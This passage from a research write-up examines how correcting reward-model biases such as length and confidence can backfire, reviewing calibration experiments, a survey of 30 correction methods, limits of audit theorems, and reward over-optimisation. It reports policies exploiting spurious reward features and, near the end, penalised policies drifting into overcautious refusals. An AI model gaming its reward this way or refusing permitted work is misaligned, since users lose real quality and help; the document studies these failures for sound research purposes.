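The calibration cut the average size of the correlation it targets, measured across all prompts pooled together, from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N selects among responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the average size rose from 0.103 to 0.116, and from 0.076 to 0.096 on the mathematics questions.

The earlier problem with pooling prompts probably explains this. If prompts that draw long responses also tend to get high scores, subtracting the pooled curve overcorrects within each prompt. On mathematics, long answers may instead come from hard problems that get low scores, which would explain why the remaining correlations there were positive.

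Measuring the correlation within prompts is better, but it still doesn't predict quality. The AllenAI model had the worst win rate in the table after the probe brought its correlation close to zero. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's win rate improved slightly after calibration, even though its correlation was then the strongest in the table. On the mathematics questions, calibration lowered the AllenAI model's accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%, while the probe barely changed it.

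Lamparth and colleagues didn't measure other spurious features in these tests, so they can't tell whether the failures were substitution or overcorrection. They also tested the calibration at only one strength, although Huang and colleagues let users adjust it. A weaker setting might have avoided some of the overshoot.

### What published corrections report

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on correcting biases in preference learning, and none reported enough to certify a successful mitigation. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting. The evidence for two of those five comes from the re-tests above, including the test of the probe that three of the same researchers had helped develop. Another 12 reported that the trained or filtered policy improved but didn't track a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining 13 didn't measure how the correction changed the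 policy's true quality.

None of the 30 measured confidence in the policy's responses, although it is one of the features a length penalty seems most likely to affect. This doesn't show that the corrections failed. Some of the 12 that improved their policies may well be clean successes, and they were not designed to meet a standard that someone else proposed later.

Correcting several biases together leaves fewer opportunities for substitution. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) criticises earlier methods for targeting a single type of bias or assuming simple linear correlations, and proposes one meant for more complex and varied biases. But Lamparth and colleagues point out that removing a reward model's reliance on many features on the audit distribution doesn't show how those features will change under optimisation.

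### Objections to the theorems

The insufficiency theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that four reference policies with different outcomes exist, but not that developers are likely to use such policies. If the policies a developer might use all have similar correlations between length, confidence and quality, they may all give the same outcome. An audit could then be a good guide to that outcome in practice, although it can't prove what the outcome will be.

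The experiments that Lamparth and colleagues cite suggest that audit scores are informative but imperfect. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise and optimised policies against them. The rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and policy performance was 0.75 under best-of-N and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. Ivison and colleagues compared four reward models, and the one with the highest RewardBench score produced the worst policy. But the policies' average results differed by only 1.2 points, and each came from a single run.

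The theorem also requires the audit distribution to differ from the reference policy's. If the audit responses come from the reference policy and the auditor knows β, the auditor can estimate the optimised policy's averages by weighting each response by exp(score / β). In the first example above, the scores have a variance of 0.3, so 1,000 weighted responses give about as precise an estimate as 740 unweighted ones. This method works only for mild optimisation. At β = 0.1, almost all the weight would fall on a few responses with extreme scores, and no realistic sample would be large enough.

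The sufficiency theorem is weak in a different way because it covers only the features on the auditor's list. If a correction led the policy to put triple spaces between words, an auditor who tracked length, confidence and sycophancy could still certify the correction as a success. An automated search like Wang and colleagues' could extend the list, but the auditor would have to measure each new feature in the optimised policy's responses. The theorem also uses averages, so an auditor relying on it would miss a correction that made half the responses more confident and the other half less confident by the same amount.

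The certificate also needs a measure of true quality, which developers usually lack when they train a reward model. Using another language model as the judge helps only if that model doesn't share the reward model's biases. If both give higher scores to confident answers, a harmful substitution will look like an improvement.

### Comparison with over-optimisation

Research on reward over-optimisation studies a related problem, in which true quality eventually falls as a policy is optimised harder against a fixed reward. Lamparth and colleagues describe formal work by Karwowski and colleagues that uses a bound on the reward's error to stop training early. Lamparth and colleagues also cite a result by Fluri and colleagues that a low average error in the reward model doesn't generally guarantee a good policy. Like the insufficiency theorem, this result limits what can be concluded from a measurement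 on fixed data, but it doesn't involve a correction.

Bias substitution can occur even with moderate optimisation, because it depends on how a correction changes the direction of the policy's shift. In the first example, stopping early would make the shift smaller without changing its direction, so the policy's responses would still become shorter and more confident than the reference policy's.

Both problems can occur in the same training run. Miao and colleagues applied a length penalty like the one in the GRPO experiment to three other language models. The penalised policies' win rates still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was overcautious refusals. But Miao and colleagues didn't compare these refusals with those of a policy trained without the penalty, so the penalty may not have caused them. Training policies with and without the penalty and comparing their refusals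 at several points would show whether the refusals came from the penalty or from optimising too long.
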